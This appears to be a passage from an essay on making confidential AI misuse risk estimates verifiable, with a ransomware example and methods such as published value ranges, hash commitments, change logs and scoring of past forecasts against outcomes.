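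A reader can find many mistakes by running the program on invented inputs. For example, if all three success rates are set to 100 percent, 50 groups make two attempts each, and each success causes $100 million of damage, the program should report $10 billion. If it reports anything else, the formula or the code is wrong. The same kind of test would have exposed the faulty formula in the US government's secret bioterrorism model. Invented inputs can't confirm the published result, and neither can the test datasets that advocates of open budget models have proposed.

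The scorer can go further by publishing a range for each secret value:

| Step | Without AI (public) | With AI (secret) | Published range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 20 percent | 30 percent | 20 to 35 percent |
| Spread to important machines | 25 percent | 40 percent | 30 to 60 percent |
| Encrypt the files | 20 percent | 25 percent | 20 to 40 percent |

The scorer deliberately did not centre the ranges on the secret values, because readers would guess the midpoints. The expected harm is $120 million a year at the lowest values in the ranges and $840 million at the highest, compared with $100 million without AI. A reader who trusts the ranges can therefore confirm that the system increases the expected harm, without learning any of the three secret estimates.

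But the ranges still suggest that the system helps most with spreading. To hide that, the scorer could publish the same range, 20 to 60 percent, for every step. The expected harm could then be anywhere from $80 million to $2.16 billion, and readers could no longer tell whether the system made things worse unless they took the scorer's word for it. In each scenario, the scorer would have to decide whether it was worse to reveal which step matters or to keep readers from checking the finding.

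A public log of changes would help readers follow revisions. Suppose the estimate rises from $300 million to $375 million, and the only change in the log is to the success rate for spreading, after new tests. Readers can work out that the rate went up by a quarter, but not that it went from 40 to 50 percent. They can also see that the scorer did not change the formula after a developer complained.

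Readers still have to trust that the secret values exist and that nobody altered them later. The scorer can prove part of this with a hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single digit in the file produces a different string. The scorer publishes the hash on the day of the estimate and keeps the file secret. Years later, an auditor can recalculate the hash from the file and confirm that it matches. The file should contain a long random number, or an attacker could try every plausible set of percentages until one produced the published string.

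Hashes would help in Florida too. If the experts had recorded a hash of the Verisk software they reviewed, anyone with the version the company was running could have seen at once that the two files differed.

Setting up a public framework might take a few weeks, and each update would add little work. The framework works well with certified redaction, because a reviewer with access to the secret file could confirm in an afternoon that the values lay within the published ranges and produced the published total.

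### Scoring past forecasts

The last check is to compare what the modellers predicted with what happened. Outsiders can do this without access to the model, so it works equally well for an open model, a closed one or an expert's guess.

CBO checks its own budget projections this way every year. It also compares its economic forecasts with those of other forecasters, including a survey of more than 40 private-sector economists. This helps show whether a large error may have been unavoidable. If every forecaster missed a recession, CBO's miss is weak evidence against its model, but CBO would need to explain the miss if the others predicted the recession.

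An accuracy record is good for revealing a lasting bias, such as revenue projections that are too low year after year, but it doesn't show the cause and takes years to build. The public needs to trust only the data on outcomes and whoever chose which forecasts to count, since a forecaster who chooses them after the outcomes are known can leave out the embarrassing ones.

Catastrophes are rare, so there are few outcomes to check forecasts against. If one scorer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack at 3 percent and another at 1 percent, it would take about 147 years in a row without one for the evidence to favour the second by 20 to 1. A single attack would favour the first by only 3 to 1.

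A scorer can build a record faster by making predictions about the steps. In the ransomware model, gangs using the AI system spread to the important machines in 40 percent of the networks they enter, compared with 25 percent without it. If investigators studied 100 break-ins by gangs using the system, they should find about 40 successes if the model is right and 25 if the system makes no difference. Chance would usually shift those counts by only 4 or 5, so a year of good data could settle the question. That data is hard to get because companies seldom report break-ins that did no harm. The NRC has an advantage because plants must report many kinds of failure, and its analysts can study the ones that might have led to an accident.

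The scorer could also predict how many of its secret hacking problems the next AI system will solve. Developers release new systems often enough that the scorer would have a useful record of predictions within a year or two. This record would show whether the scorer understood how fast the systems were improving, but not whether it was right about how much damage criminals would do with them.

Even a good forecast can look wrong if people act on it. If companies divide up their networks because of the $300 million estimate, fewer attacks will succeed and the harm may stay at $100 million. The scorer should therefore publish forecasts of the harm both with and without improved defences, so that its record doesn't suffer when companies heed the warning.
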